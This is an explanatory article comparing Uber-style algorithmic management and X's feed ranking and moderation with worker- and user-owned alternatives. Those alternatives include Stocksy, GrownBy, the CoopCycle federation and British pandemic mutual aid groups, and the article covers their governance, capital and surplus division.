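# Platform cooperatives, mutual aid and member-owned services as alternatives to platforms run by company algorithms

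## How companies govern platforms by algorithm, and what the alternatives are

A platform is a digital service that connects different groups of users, such as drivers and riders, and sets the terms on which they deal. Examples include the ride-hailing service Uber, the short-video service TikTok and the social network X, formerly Twitter. The company that owns a platform usually decides who gets which job, what the job pays, which posts people see and whose account it closes, and it carries out most of those decisions through software. Some workers and users have instead tried to run such services themselves, as platform cooperatives, mutual aid networks and member-owned digital services.

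### One ride through a company platform

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price and rate work and to discipline workers. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, describe its usual features in app-based work: constant monitoring and assessment, decisions that take effect automatically, and an opaque system in place of a boss. They interviewed 16 app-based workers in India, along with 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Many of the workers believed that people made the decisions, such as a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore". They were partly right, because people at the company chose the software's goals. The software decides each case in seconds, but even a single ride involves many of those earlier human choices.

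When a rider requests a car, the platform decides which driver to offer the trip to, a step known as dispatch. In its early days Uber picked the closest free driver. According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the system now waits a few seconds, gathers nearby requests and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. In the company's example, two riders wait two and nine minutes under the old rule, eleven in total, and four minutes each under batching, eight in total. Batching cuts the total by three minutes but doubles the first rider's wait. Uber made this change without asking riders or drivers. Most riders might well vote for it, but drivers might prefer a different rule, such as one that favours whoever has gone longest without a job.

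The software also sets the price. In the United States, Uber bases its upfront fares on the estimated distance and duration, traffic, weather, the number of available drivers, and current and past demand. Fares rise when demand exceeds supply ("surge pricing"). Uber says it does not use riders' personal data to set fares, though it may use that data to offer discounts.

Since 2023, at least in Britain, Uber has calculated the driver's pay separately from the passenger's fare. Until then it charged by time and distance and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. Under the new system, which Uber calls dynamic pricing, fare and pay vary independently from trip to trip, partly on factors that Uber does not disclose. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, who obtained their records under data protection law.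 The research was done with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their own data. Uber's median cut had risen from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it exceeded half the fare. The cut tended to be largest on the most expensive trips. The mean cut stayed at 25% because on some trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber's statement that its average share has barely moved and the drivers' suspicion that it often takes more can therefore both be true.

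Average hourly pay also fell, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are adjusted for inflation and count time spent waiting for jobs, but drivers still had to cover fuel and insurance out of them. Of the 114 drivers with records from both before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour. However, the drivers were volunteers, and the study cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as shifts in passenger demand or in the number of drivers. It is therefore weak evidence that dynamic pricing lowered hourly pay, though much stronger evidence that the share now varies from trip to trip, since that follows directly from how the software calculates it.

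Passengers rate their Uber drivers after a ride. According to Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, a US driver's score is the average of the last 500 ratings, excluding those the company judges to be biased or given for reasons beyond the driver's control. A driver whose score falls below the city's minimum can lose access to some or all of the platform. The Indian platforms that Kumar and Narayanan examined also track complaints, travel efficiency and how many offers a worker accepts, and they use these scores in later decisions. Workers rarely know how much the scores count. One driver told Binns and colleagues about turning down two jobs, hearing nothing for a while, and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?"

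The last decision is deactivation, the removal or suspension of an account. Uber says the most common causes are expired documents and failed identity checks, which compare a driver's selfie with the profile photo. It uses both automated systems and human specialists to look for fraud, and in most cases lets drivers request a review in the app. Workers describe a rougher process. In a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas for Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), 40 reported at least one deactivation, and nearly half of those said the platform had eventually cleared them. The sample was not representative, so it can't provide an error rate for the industry, but it does suggest that wrongful deactivations are not just isolated cases. One worker in India told Kumar and Narayanan that he was penalized for not wearing the company T-shirt in a selfie, although he had been wearing it.

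### Ranking and moderation on a social platform

A social network has no fares to set. What it distributes is attention, and the main tool is ranking. X published the code behind its feed in March 2023, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs how that version worked. Each time a user opened the feed, the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A model then estimated, for every post, the probability that this user would reply to it, repost it, like it, react badly to it and so on. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

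score = (reply weight × probability of a reply) + (like weight × probability of a like) + …

X sets policy through the weights its algorithm uses to score posts. When the reply weight was 13.5, a post with a 10% chance of drawing a reply gained 1.35 points from that chance. X lowered the weight on its own authority, and at the value of 5.0 it published in August 2026, the same post would gain 0.5 points.

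Few large networks publish as much of their code as X does, but the release is incomplete. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that most components depend on settings that the published code leaves neutral or switched off, so readers can see which mechanisms exist but not how strongly they act. The release also omits the ranking models and Grok, the language model that labels posts as "slop" or "low quality", and the code does not define those terms.

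Platforms also moderate, meaning they remove or restrict posts and accounts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to file a record of each such decision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records from the eight largest social platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok fully automated 91% of its decisions. The share at other companies is unclear. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation although it made them almost instantly, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but classed no individual decision as fully automated. In the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which covers all 367 platforms that file records, including online shops,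 43% of decisions over six months of 2026 were recorded as fully automated.

In the first half of 2025, 99% of content moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This figure probably slightly overstates the role of private rules, because some platforms, including LinkedIn and Pinterest, record posts that break both the law and their terms as violations of their terms alone.

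### Four questions about who governs

Centralised platform governance is an arrangement in which one owner makes, changes and enforces a platform's rules, largely through software that users cannot inspect or vote on. How far a given service fits that description depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who can change a rule?
- Who can inspect it?
- Who can appeal a decision?
- What does leaving cost?

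The company that runs a platform can change its rules within any limits set by law. Human Rights Watch found that all seven US platforms it examined set pay unilaterally. Unilateral changes can also favour workers. In February 2024 Lyft, Uber's main American rival, guaranteed its drivers a minimum share of what riders pay. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026), which uses data supplied by Lyft, presents such moves as a possible alternative to minimum pay laws. But a company can generally withdraw what it has granted. Workers can also apply pressure from outside. In a Delhi strike that Kumar and Narayanan observed, delivery workers stopped taking orders until the company raised their pay. Such pressure can win a better rule, but the company still decides any later changes.

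Inspection is difficult in practice. After the 2023 change, Uber stopped showing UK drivers what the passenger had paid, and it bars them from asking. An advocacy group and a university team had to rely on a legal right to recover the figures. Since the end of 2024, the company has shown drivers its average weekly cut, but not its cut on each trip.

Users appeal first to the company, and some of these appeals succeed. The European Commission reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. This does not mean that 30% of all decisions are mistaken, because people contest the ones they think are wrong. The Digital Services Act also lets users appeal to independent settlement bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. But these bodies reviewed only about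 1,800 disputes. Workers in India had nothing comparable, and several complained of chatbots that could not handle a dispute about pay.

How hard it is to leave a platform varies more than critics of platforms tend to admit. Many drivers run two apps at once, and one of the people Kumar and Narayanan interviewed argued that this forces platforms to pay fairly. But a driver who switches loses years of ratings, so Kumar and Narayanan recommend letting workers carry their reputations between platforms. Leaving a social network is harder because the user's friends and audience stay behind. This is an example of what economists call a network effect, in which a platform becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

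### The alternatives

The International Cooperative Alliance, the movement's world body, defines a cooperative as "an autonomous association of persons united voluntarily" to meet common economic, social and cultural needs through an enterprise they jointly own and democratically control. Members normally have one vote each, however much money they have put in. The Alliance also sets out seven principles. A cooperative should let people join freely, give its members democratic control, have them contribute fairly to its capital, stay autonomous, teach people how cooperatives work, help other cooperatives and look after its community. *Mapping Platform Cooperatives* (Tortorici, 2025) acknowledges that critics find these principles vague, notably on what democratic control requires in practice.

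A platform cooperative is a cooperative whose main business is a digital platform, owned and governed by the workers or users who depend on it. The Drivers Cooperative in the United States and Bharat Taxi in India apply the idea to ride-hailing. For years the movement's own definition was broader and covered any cooperative that sold something through a website. Tortorici counts an organisation as a platform only if at least half of its transactions pass through the platform and it runs a marketplace between different types of user. A cooperative grocery that posts its opening hours online and takes a few orders there fails on both counts, as does a small software cooperative that sells its own work to clients. Only 27 of the 86 organisations that answered Tortorici's survey qualified as active platform cooperatives. The test can also give awkward results, since a taxi cooperative that takes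 60% of its bookings by telephone would not qualify until more of its customers booked through the platform.

Drivers alone may own the platform, or they may share control with customers and restaurants in a multi-stakeholder cooperative, where each group may form its own class of member. Cooperatives can also be members of a larger cooperative, called a federation, often to share software. CoopCycle, a federation of around 40 bicycle-delivery cooperatives, owns a platform that its members use to differing degrees.

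Mutual aid networks have their own tradition and usually sell nothing. People in them meet one another's needs directly and voluntarily, with no means test and no fixed division between givers and receivers. Someone who collects a neighbour's prescription this week may ask for a lift next week. Any software they use may be just a chat group and a shared spreadsheet.

A member-owned digital service is an online service that its users own and govern, such as a social network, a music shop or a cloud host. The category overlaps with platform cooperatives. A music shop owned by its artists and listeners could count as both, but a cloud host that rents storage to its members fails Tortorici's test for a platform cooperative because it has no marketplace.

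The formal answers to the four questions differ between these models:

| | Platform cooperative | Mutual aid network | Member-owned digital service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change a rule? | Members, by vote or through a board they elect | Whoever takes part, mostly by discussion | Members, by vote or through a board they elect |
| Who can inspect it? | Members, provided the cooperative controls its software | Everyone, where people match needs and offers by hand | Members, and outsiders too if the service publishes its code |
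| Who can appeal? | A member, to fellow members or a body they elect | Anyone, to the group itself, often without a set procedure | A user, to moderators who answer to the membership |
| What does leaving cost? | A vote, a share of any surplus, and the work the platform supplies | Little money, but possibly help and personal ties | Contacts and past posts, unless the user can take them along |

The conditions in the second row matter a great deal. For example, a drivers' cooperative that rents its dispatch software from an outside firm can vote on fares but may be unable to find out why one member gets more trips than another.

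Cooperators usually date their movement from 1844, when a group of workers in Rochdale, in northern England, opened a shop that they owned together. Platform cooperatives got their name in 2014, in separate writings by the lawyer Janelle Orsi, the journalist Nathan Schneider and the scholars Trebor Scholz and Juliet Schor. A report by Scholz for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation spread the term in several languages from 2016. Scholz's Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a research and advocacy network in New York, has since turned to AI. Its 2025 conference in Istanbul looked at how cooperatives were already using AI, such as to manage shared data. The organisers expected more than 160 participants from 40 countries at the next conference, in Bangkok from 12 to 15 November 2026. According to Co-operative News' *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (2026), their aim was to turn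 scattered experiments into an economy that people can govern together.

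## The case for platforms owned by their workers and users

In one of the 2014 essays that gave platform cooperatives their name, Scholz invited readers to imagine copying the "algorithmic heart" of services such as Uber and running it under different owners, with fair working conditions. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperatives x Fairwork* traces the idea back to that passage. Schneider argued along similar lines, and in 2016 the two published a book of essays they had edited, *Ours to Hack and to Own*. Their case comes down to three steps:

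1. The owner of a platform sets its rules.
2. Investors want different rules from the people who work on the platform or use it.
3. Therefore, the people who depend on the platform should own it.

The conclusion also rests on the democratic principle that people should have a say in making the rules they live under. A critic can accept that principle and still object to every step of the argument.

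### Objections to the argument

Uber changed how it dispatches and pays drivers without needing anyone's consent, which fits the claim that the owner sets the rules. But a legislature can take decisions away from an owner without changing who owns the company, for example by fixing the driver's share of each fare.

Owning a platform can also give members less control than it seems to. De Cler (2026), in *Digital community supported agriculture*, studied GrownBy, an American marketplace owned by a farmers' cooperative, where farms sell directly to customers, many of whom pay in advance for a share of the season's harvest. Many farms join to accept federal food benefits online, and they then have to arrange their sales to suit US government regulations, which the members cannot vote to change. Owners therefore decide only what law and outside pressure leave open, though on most platforms that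 still includes dispatch, prices and how much ratings count.

Investors' and workers' interests conflict over each fare, because once the passenger has paid, every extra dollar for the driver is a dollar less for the company. GrownBy's co-founder gave de Cler two examples from farming, based on the other co-founder's experience with platforms funded by venture capital. A platform doubled its prices within a year. It also began to compete with her farm by collecting food from other farms and opening a pick-up site across from hers. Both examples come from a competitor of these platforms, and they don't show how common such behaviour is.

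Investors and workers also share interests, such as more customers and shorter waits. Users sometimes benefit from investors' money too. Food delivery companies have used it to charge very low prices while trying to drive out rivals, and customers who enjoy those prices may see little reason to want a different owner.

A more serious difficulty is that the workers and users who would replace the investors also disagree with one another. Passengers want low fares, while drivers want high ones. Existing workers may want fewer newcomers. Stocksy, a Canadian cooperative that licenses photographs and video, announced a yearly vote in which members could freeze membership growth for the following year, according to GDUSA's *Stocksy Member-Owners Open Door to New Contributors*. A freeze protects the sales of current members, and the photographers it would keep out have no vote on it. Member ownership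 removes the conflict with outside investors, but members must still settle these other conflicts.

Even a real conflict of interest doesn't show that workers should own the platform. A law or a union contract might resolve it without asking drivers to run a company. Advocates can reply that outside rules cover only the problems someone foresaw, while the owner decides everything else, including how to respond to new rules. This is probably their best argument, because software gives a platform's owner so many small decisions to make. It is much weaker where members don't have the time or desire to make those decisions.

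More than 900 farmers used GrownBy in 2024. A share cost just $250, but only 16 farms, fewer than one in fifty of the platform's users, had become member-owners. The other farmers may have been content with the service, or too busy to help govern it.

In *Co-operatives, Work, and the Digital Economy*, De Peuter, de Verteuil and Machaka reviewed 100 publications from 2015 to mid-2021 and described the field as largely led by advocates of cooperatives. Many of those advocates were cautious and saw cooperatives as one remedy among several. Tortorici's survey also found few working examples to learn from.

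### Joining, voting and hiring managers

On paper, a cooperative's chain of command looks like an ordinary company's. The owners elect directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. The main difference is who the owners are and how many votes each one has.

In a worker cooperative, only people who work in the business can be members. New York law requires worker cooperatives to offer membership to all regular employees, full-time or part-time, once they complete their probation. Each member owns exactly one voting share, and nobody else may own one. A platform whose workers are self-employed needs another test of whether someone is seriously taking part, such as a first sale or a minimum number of trips.

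The price of a share ranges from very little to tens of thousands of dollars, according to the US Federation of Worker Cooperatives' *Setting Membership Fees* (2021). The board usually sets it. The Federation accepts increases in line with inflation but advises boards to preserve the initial value, so that newcomers can still afford to join a cooperative that has done well. Founding members therefore give up the increase in share value that a company's founders expect as the business grows.

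Stocksy publishes its rules in unusual detail, which makes it a good example of how the parts fit together. Its founders, Bruce Livingstone and Brianna Wettlaufer, had run iStockphoto, a stock photography site that Getty Images bought in 2006 for $50 million. *Stocksy United* (Brodsky and Azhar, 2019) reports that iStockphoto paid photographers 15% to 45% of each sale and Getty paid 20% to 30%, and that the two founders came to think this unfair. They opened Stocksy in 2013 with 220 artists. Stocksy tells prospective members that it gives artists 50% of a regular purchase and 75% of an extended licence.

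Stocksy is a multi-stakeholder cooperative with three classes of member: in January 2026 it had 4 advisers, 48 staff members and about 1,850 artists. Each member buys a share for one dollar, which Stocksy deducts from an artist's account at the first sale or from a staff member's pay after a 90-day probation. Stocksy's *Can members purchase more shares in the Co-op?* explains that advisers can buy up to 200 shares and staff can buy one more for each year of service, but extra shares bring no extra votes and members cannot transfer their shares. An outsider therefore cannot take control by buying out the members one at a time.

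Representation on the board is less equal. Under Stocksy's rules, advisers can elect up to five of the nine directors, while staff and artists can elect two each. The artists therefore have one seat for about every 925 members, and the advisers can elect more directors than they have members. All four advisers sat on the board in January 2026, and they held at least half of its seats if the other classes had filled theirs. Every member has one vote on a resolution, so the artists can easily outvote everyone else, but the board largely controls which proposals reach a vote.

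Suppose an artist wants to change how Stocksy's search page ranks images. Under Stocksy's published procedure, the artist posts the idea to the members' forum and a vote opens. Once a tenth of the artists have voted, currently about 185 people, voting stays open for seven more days. If most votes are in favour, the idea goes to the board's next quarterly meeting. The board can adopt it, reject it, or send it back to the members as a formal resolution, so it can stop a popular idea before the members get a binding vote. If the members pass the resolution, headquarters decides how to carry it out and how urgently.

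The board also appoints the chief executive, who chooses the other executives. Directors have to attend only one meeting a quarter, plus the annual general meeting and a budget review in December. On that schedule, they can set strategy but can't oversee routine software decisions. The staff would probably decide on a change to the search ranking unless a member raised it.

### Raising capital without selling votes

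Membership shares rarely raise much money. At a dollar each, all of Stocksy's shares would bring in about $1,900. GrownBy's 16 member farms would have contributed $4,000 in total, too little to pay for much software.

Members also have little reason to invest more than they must. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Understanding Cooperative Equity* points out that a cooperative distributes its earnings according to how much each member uses it. A driver who invests an extra $5,000 but takes the same number of trips gets no larger share of the surplus.

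A cooperative can raise capital by selling preferred stock, which pays a dividend and can be open to non-members. Only membership stock carries full voting rights, according to the University of Wisconsin Center for Cooperatives (2015). The cooperative can announce the dividend rate in advance, but whether it pays depends on its profits and on a board that the members control. Investors therefore take a risk with little say in how the business is run. Some will accept that because they support the cause, but others will want a higher return or put their money elsewhere. Keeping the votes with the members makes capital harder to raise, which matters most for a platform that must pay for software before it has many customers.

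GrownBy got around this largely through grants. The US Department of Agriculture funded the original plan through a farmers' non-profit, and a private foundation then paid for the engineers for several years. Its later funding sources include cooperative loans, individual investors, crowdfunding and a regional venture fund. It also charges a 2% fee on payments, which it encourages customers to cover. Grants spared GrownBy the early pressure for profit that venture capital brings, but its staff spend time applying for them, and funders can change their priorities as easily as investors can.

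### Dividing a surplus

The US Department of Agriculture describes a cooperative's purpose as serving its members at the lowest possible cost. Because nobody knows the exact cost of a trip or a sale until the year is over, the cooperative charges somewhat more than it expects to need. At the end of the year, it calculates its surplus and refunds it to members in proportion to their use, a payment called a patronage dividend.

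Suppose a drivers' cooperative ends the year with a surplus of $100,000. It keeps 30% in reserve and pays the remaining $70,000 to its drivers according to the number of trips each one made:

dividend = $70,000 × (member's trips ÷ all trips)

A driver who made 2% of the trips receives $1,400. If a company paid out the same $70,000 by shareholding, trips would count for nothing:

| | Paid by patronage | Paid by shareholding |
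|---|---|---|
| Driver with 2% of trips and no investment shares | $1,400 | $0 |
| Driver with 2% of trips and 0.1% of investment shares | $1,400 | $70 |
| Investor with no trips and 40% of investment shares | $0 | $28,000 |

In a company, the $30,000 in reserve adds to the value of the shares, so the investor with 40% of them has a $12,000 interest in it. A cooperative can record reserves in the names of individual members or hold them collectively. A collective reserve is kept for later members, so a driver who leaves has no personal claim to it, and the fixed share price doesn't reflect it. This creates what economists call the horizon problem, in which a driver who plans to retire next year has good reason to vote for a large dividend now and against new software that will pay for itself in five years.

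The members also have to decide how to measure use, and their choice moves money from some members to others. If the driver in the example specialised in long airport runs and brought in 3% of the fares, a dividend based on fares would be $2,100. Drivers who make many short trips would prefer a dividend based on the number of trips.

The dividend is also a poor measure of what a cooperative does for its workers. If the drivers in the example made 50,000 trips in total, the payout comes to $1.40 a trip. The cooperative could have given them the same money sooner by taking $1.40 less from each fare, and it would then have reported a much smaller surplus.

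The royalty rate matters far more to a Stocksy artist's income than dividends do. In 2015, when annual revenue doubled to $7.9 million, Stocksy paid $4.3 million in royalties and its first dividends, of $200,000. In 2017 it paid artists $5.7 million in royalties and $300,000 in dividends, so the dividends added only about 5%.

According to Stocksy's *What is patronage?*, the board sets aside reserves, covers any past deficits and may give some of the surplus to charity before it decides how much to distribute. Advisers then receive 5% of the payout in equal parts, staff 5% according to length of service, and artists 90% in proportion to the royalties they earned. In *Patronage*, Cook (2021), Stocksy's chief executive, announced a payout of $568,000, the largest up to that time. The formula gives artists $511,200 and each of the other classes $28,400. With the membership of January 2026, the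 average artist would have received about $276 and each adviser $7,100. Stocksy's published list of payouts covers five financial years between 2015 and 2020 and totals $1.6 million.

### One class of owner or several

Some of Stocksy's rules look odd for a cooperative of artists, particularly the number of seats it gives to advisers. *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), by the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann, suggests a reason for them in its theory of why different industries have different kinds of owner.

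Hansmann defined ownership as the right to control a firm combined with the right to its remaining profits. Investors usually hold both rights, but workers, customers or suppliers could hold them instead. Those who don't own the firm have to deal with it by contract, and may get a bad bargain if it has little competition or knows much more than they do. Owners have to supervise the managers, bear the risk of losses and reach decisions together. In Hansmann's account, the most efficient owners are those who keep the total of these costs lowest.

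Owners find it harder to make decisions together when they want different things. Investors can agree easily because nearly all of them want the firm to be worth more, and the partners in a law firm can agree on a good deal because they do similar work. Drivers and passengers who owned a platform together would have to argue over every fare, and the losing side might stop taking part. Hansmann observed that large firms very rarely divide ownership between different groups such as workers and customers, even in industries where one of those groups has succeeded as sole owner.

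Parts of this theory support the case for worker ownership of platforms. Uber knows what each passenger paid and the driver doesn't, and a driver who leaves a platform loses years of ratings. In Hansmann's terms, the driver's cost of dealing with the company by contract is high. Drivers also do much the same job, so the members of a drivers-only cooperative ought to agree fairly easily.

*Gigs of their own*, which compares older worker cooperatives with those on platforms, argues that workers who provide a service individually need less capital than workers who share a factory, which makes a cooperative easier to start. But working individually also means that members can compete with one another for jobs. A full-time driver might want dispatch to favour members who depend on the platform for their living, while someone who drives only on Saturday nights would object. Even a cooperative with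 a single class of member can contain the mixed interests that worried Hansmann.

Advocates of multi-stakeholder cooperatives accept more disagreement to include people whom a single-class cooperative would leave out. GrownBy did this in 2023, when it opened membership to its employees as minority owners. Farmers want low fees and employees want good pay, so their interests conflict, but De Cler found that lack of time was a more immediate problem. Several employees also farmed or had children to look after, and one was unsure how much energy would be left for governing. None of the engineers were members at the time of the study. One employee thought it would be "unfair and weird" for the business team to decide things cooperatively while the engineers worked under a hierarchy. De Cler's evidence on this is thin, since it comes from six interviews conducted when employee membership had only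 just begun.

Stocksy has kept such disagreements manageable by settling the most divisive matters in advance. Its rules fix how the classes of members split a dividend, so they don't have to bargain over it each year. Staff and artists have two board seats each, which gives the advisers the deciding vote when the two groups disagree. This probably makes decisions easier, as Hansmann's theory would predict, but it also means the artists, who make up about 97% of the members, can't elect a majority of the board.

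Even so, Stocksy has lasted more than a decade with mixed ownership, which counts against any strong reading of Hansmann. Its membership has been fairly stable, with 2,000 members reported in March 2023 (Stocksy, 2023) and about 1,900 in January 2026. Michelle Sadler, its operations and governance director, told Love in *Co-op Stands Out In Stock Photo Industry* that competitors now imitate its style. She also said that some clients stay because Stocksy refuses AI-generated images, since they need pictures made by people and cleared for legal use.

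### CoopCycle and the federation model

In a federation, each local group has its own cooperative and shares only what is too expensive to build alone. CoopCycle, the federation of bicycle-delivery cooperatives, began in France in 2017 after some delivery companies had failed or abruptly left local markets. A programmer recreated the kind of software those companies used, much as Scholz had suggested. Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis (2024), in *The Transformative Potential of Platform Cooperativism*, report that CoopCycle left out some familiar features, including customer ratings and prices that change with demand. Riders can turn down a job without losing pay or status. A change of ownership alone would not have been enough, because the new owners wanted a different product.

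Each cooperative runs its own copy of the software, keeps its own data and sets its own prices. The federation develops the shared code, trains new members and negotiates for insurance and large contracts. In 2022 it did this with three employees, two of them developers. Member cooperatives paid up to 2.5% of their value added (roughly sales minus the goods and services they buy), with a minimum of €500 a year. At the full rate, a cooperative with €100,000 of value added would pay €2,500, far less than the cost of writing its own delivery app. These dues made up about half of the federation's income, and the rest came from grants and services it sold.

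CoopCycle also restricts who may use its code commercially. Ordinary open-source licences let anyone use the code, including its authors' competitors. CoopCycle's licence, Coopyleft, allows commercial use only by cooperatives that employ their workers, or by organisations that meet official French, European or other national criteria for the "social and solidarity economy". An informal group of riders can join if it promises to become a cooperative within two years.

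The licence prohibits a large delivery company from using the code against the people who wrote it. But it also excludes cooperatives of self-employed riders, unless they qualify under the other criteria, and it fails the usual definition of open source, which forbids restrictions on who may use a program. Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis, who support the project, acknowledge that CoopCycle has restricted access to a shared resource, though they think this may make sense for a young organisation. The licence does not stop a well-funded company from writing similar software.

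At the federation's annual assembly, each cooperative has one vote, whatever its size. This protects small members, but gives a rider in a cooperative of five ten times the influence of a rider in a cooperative of fifty. Wisconsin law lets a cooperative add to a member organisation's single vote up to one more for each person in it, so these two cooperatives could have 6 and 51 votes. It also lets a cooperative base votes on how much business each member does.

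A federation also leaves fewer decisions for everyone to make together. A cooperative in Berlin doesn't need to agree with one in Barcelona about delivery fees. Some disagreements still arise. European members committed to bicycles disagreed with South American members who used motorcycles, and they reached a compromise. Growth has also made agreement harder. CoopCycle had 67 member cooperatives in ten countries in 2022, though another count gives about 40. One person told Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis, "We are becoming too big to be fully democratic." By then the assembly had elected a board to handle everyday business, and the federation was becoming a multi-stakeholder cooperative under French law, with separate classes for the delivery cooperatives, its own employees and the volunteers who had started it.

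## The case for mutual aid networks

Unlike CoopCycle, most mutual aid networks have no board or shares and are not legal entities. Neighbours shop for one another, drive one another to appointments or help with rent, and the network lasts as long as enough of them keep doing it. Because the networks own so little, advocates care less about ownership than about who decides which people get help, and on what terms.

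### What the advocates argue

Mutual aid owes much of its name and history to Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist. In *Mutual Aid* (1902), he answered writers who saw only struggle in nature and history by arguing that animals that live together and protect one another are the most numerous and prosperous. He traced the same habit in people through clans, village communities and medieval guilds. He conceded that individuals also struggle for advantage, that this can free them from rigid customs, and that nobody can measure the two tendencies against each other. The book makes a good case that people can organise help without state orders, but it offers little guidance on whether a network in a particular street will work.

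Dean Spade, an American law professor, is the best-known recent advocate of mutual aid. According to the Barnard Center for Research on Women's *We Keep Each Other Safe* (2020), Spade stresses in a 2020 book that people usually organise mutual aid because they expect existing systems to fail them. Spade gives other reasons in the article *Solidarity Not Charity* (2020).

One argument for mutual aid networks is that people who live with a problem know most about it. In January 2026, during a large federal immigration operation in Minnesota, a food group in Minneapolis wanted to reach families who were afraid to leave home. It couldn't go door to door, so it asked teachers which families needed groceries, the Sahan Journal reported. In Sahadi's *What others can learn from how Minnesota helped its most vulnerable residents*, Rachel Sayre, the city's director of emergency management, said that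 volunteer groups move fastest because they hear directly from neighbours.

Spade also argues that help should come without conditions. Charities and public agencies often demand sobriety, a curfew or a parenting course, and the US disaster agency turns away survivors who can't confirm an earlier address, which excludes people who were already homeless. But money is limited. A group that can pay rent for 60 families and hears from 200 has to choose, and without criteria it may favour whoever asked first or knows a coordinator. It could help the families closest to eviction first, which ranks them by urgency without judging whether they deserve help.

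The most ambitious claim is that organising aid builds the power to change the conditions that made it necessary. People who come to a group because they face eviction, for example, meet others with the same landlord. They learn to run meetings and settle disputes, and some stay to campaign. Spade's main example is the Black Panther Party, whose free breakfasts for children drew families into its politics. In 1969 the head of the FBI called the breakfasts potentially the greatest threat to official efforts to destroy the party. A federal school breakfast programme now feeds millions of children, which Spade regards as co-optation. Many parents would probably call it a victory, although the Panthers can't take all the credit, because the federal programme began as a pilot in 1966.

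Evidence for this last claim is mostly anecdotal. In The Conversation's *Minneapolis united when federal immigration operations surged*, a doctoral researcher who has worked in the city since 2019 traces its networks to the pandemic and the aftermath of George Floyd's killing by police. The Stanford Social Innovation Review likewise credits years of preparation by immigrant- and refugee-led networks. These accounts suggest that people who have organised once can do so again quickly, but they don't show that those people can change the policy that created the need.

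### Charity, cooperatives and time banks

In a mutual aid network, the people who receive help can also give it and take part in running the group, whereas in a charity, donors and staff decide who gets help. *Communities Vs Corona Virus*, a sympathetic British report on the groups that formed during the pandemic, concedes that their work may look much like charity, since people with more were generally helping people with less. But it maintains that the spirit was different because neighbours acted as equals against a shared threat.

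Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues (2023), in *'All together now'*, interviewed 17 people who had volunteered in south-east England during the first lockdown. Only four had received help themselves, but several described one community in which people who gave help might later need it. The researchers concluded that this feeling came more from psychological benefit than from actual exchange. Because the study recruited volunteers, it would have missed people who mainly received help, so it can't show how often help went both ways.

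A mutual aid network is less formal than a cooperative, which has shares, votes and dividends. The network has no surplus to divide and often no list of members. This makes it easy to start, but nobody in it has an enforceable claim. Someone whose groceries don't arrive can only ask again, whereas a Stocksy artist can point to a published royalty rate.

A time bank is closer to mutual aid, but it keeps accounts. Someone who spends two hours driving a neighbour to hospital earns two credits, which they can exchange for two hours of help from anyone else in the scheme. An hour of gardening normally counts the same as an hour of legal advice. Time banks are therefore built on equivalence, which Kropotkin thought was a lower principle than "freely giving more than one expects to receive".

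The accounts do show who is doing most of the work, and people who dislike accepting favours may find it easier to accept help they have earned. But someone who is bedridden can run up a debt with no way to repay it, unless the scheme forgives debts or other members donate hours. Mutual aid networks avoid that problem by keeping no record of what anyone owes, but a few people may end up doing most of the giving.

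### How a network handles a request

*More Than a COVID-19 Response* (Fernandes-Jesus, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the daily work. It draws on interviews with 32 organisers from 29 British groups between September 2020 and January 2021. Most of the groups had no legal status or formal chair, though a few people usually coordinated the rest.

In most British groups, people who needed help got in touch directly, according to the LSE Covid 19 Blog's *Where next for Britain's 4,300 mutual aid groups?*. Some groups ran telephone helplines, and volunteers put leaflets through doors to reach people who didn't use Facebook. When someone asked for help, a coordinator found a volunteer. Noah, an organiser, told Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues how his group kept shopping trips simple. The volunteer got a shopping list and a phone number, rang to agree a time, did the shopping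 and sent the group the receipt.

Each of the usual tools does part of this job. Chat groups spread requests quickly, but new messages push old ones out of sight. Online forms collect the same details from everyone, so coordinators don't have to ring back to ask about allergies. Spreadsheets show which requests are still open and who has taken the others. In Canada, people organised through public Facebook groups and labelled many posts with tags such as "#offer" or "#iso" ("in search of"). *Solidarity Not Charity* (2024), a doctoral dissertation that shares Spade's title, examined the two most widely used mutual aid platforms of the pandemic's first year. It recommends standard request forms and more equal visibility for requests, so that a few popular posts don't crowd out the rest.

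Handling money is awkward for a group with no legal status. Many volunteers paid for their own petrol and printing. For larger sums, some British groups relied on the legal status of an established body. In one Scottish group, a housing association's finance team held the money and paid it out. Drury and Ntontis (2022) report in *Case study* that others applied for grants through a registered community organisation, and that some later became charities themselves. But Theo, a London organiser, told Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues that official status would have ruled out some of his group's work and lost it the trust of migrants and refugees.

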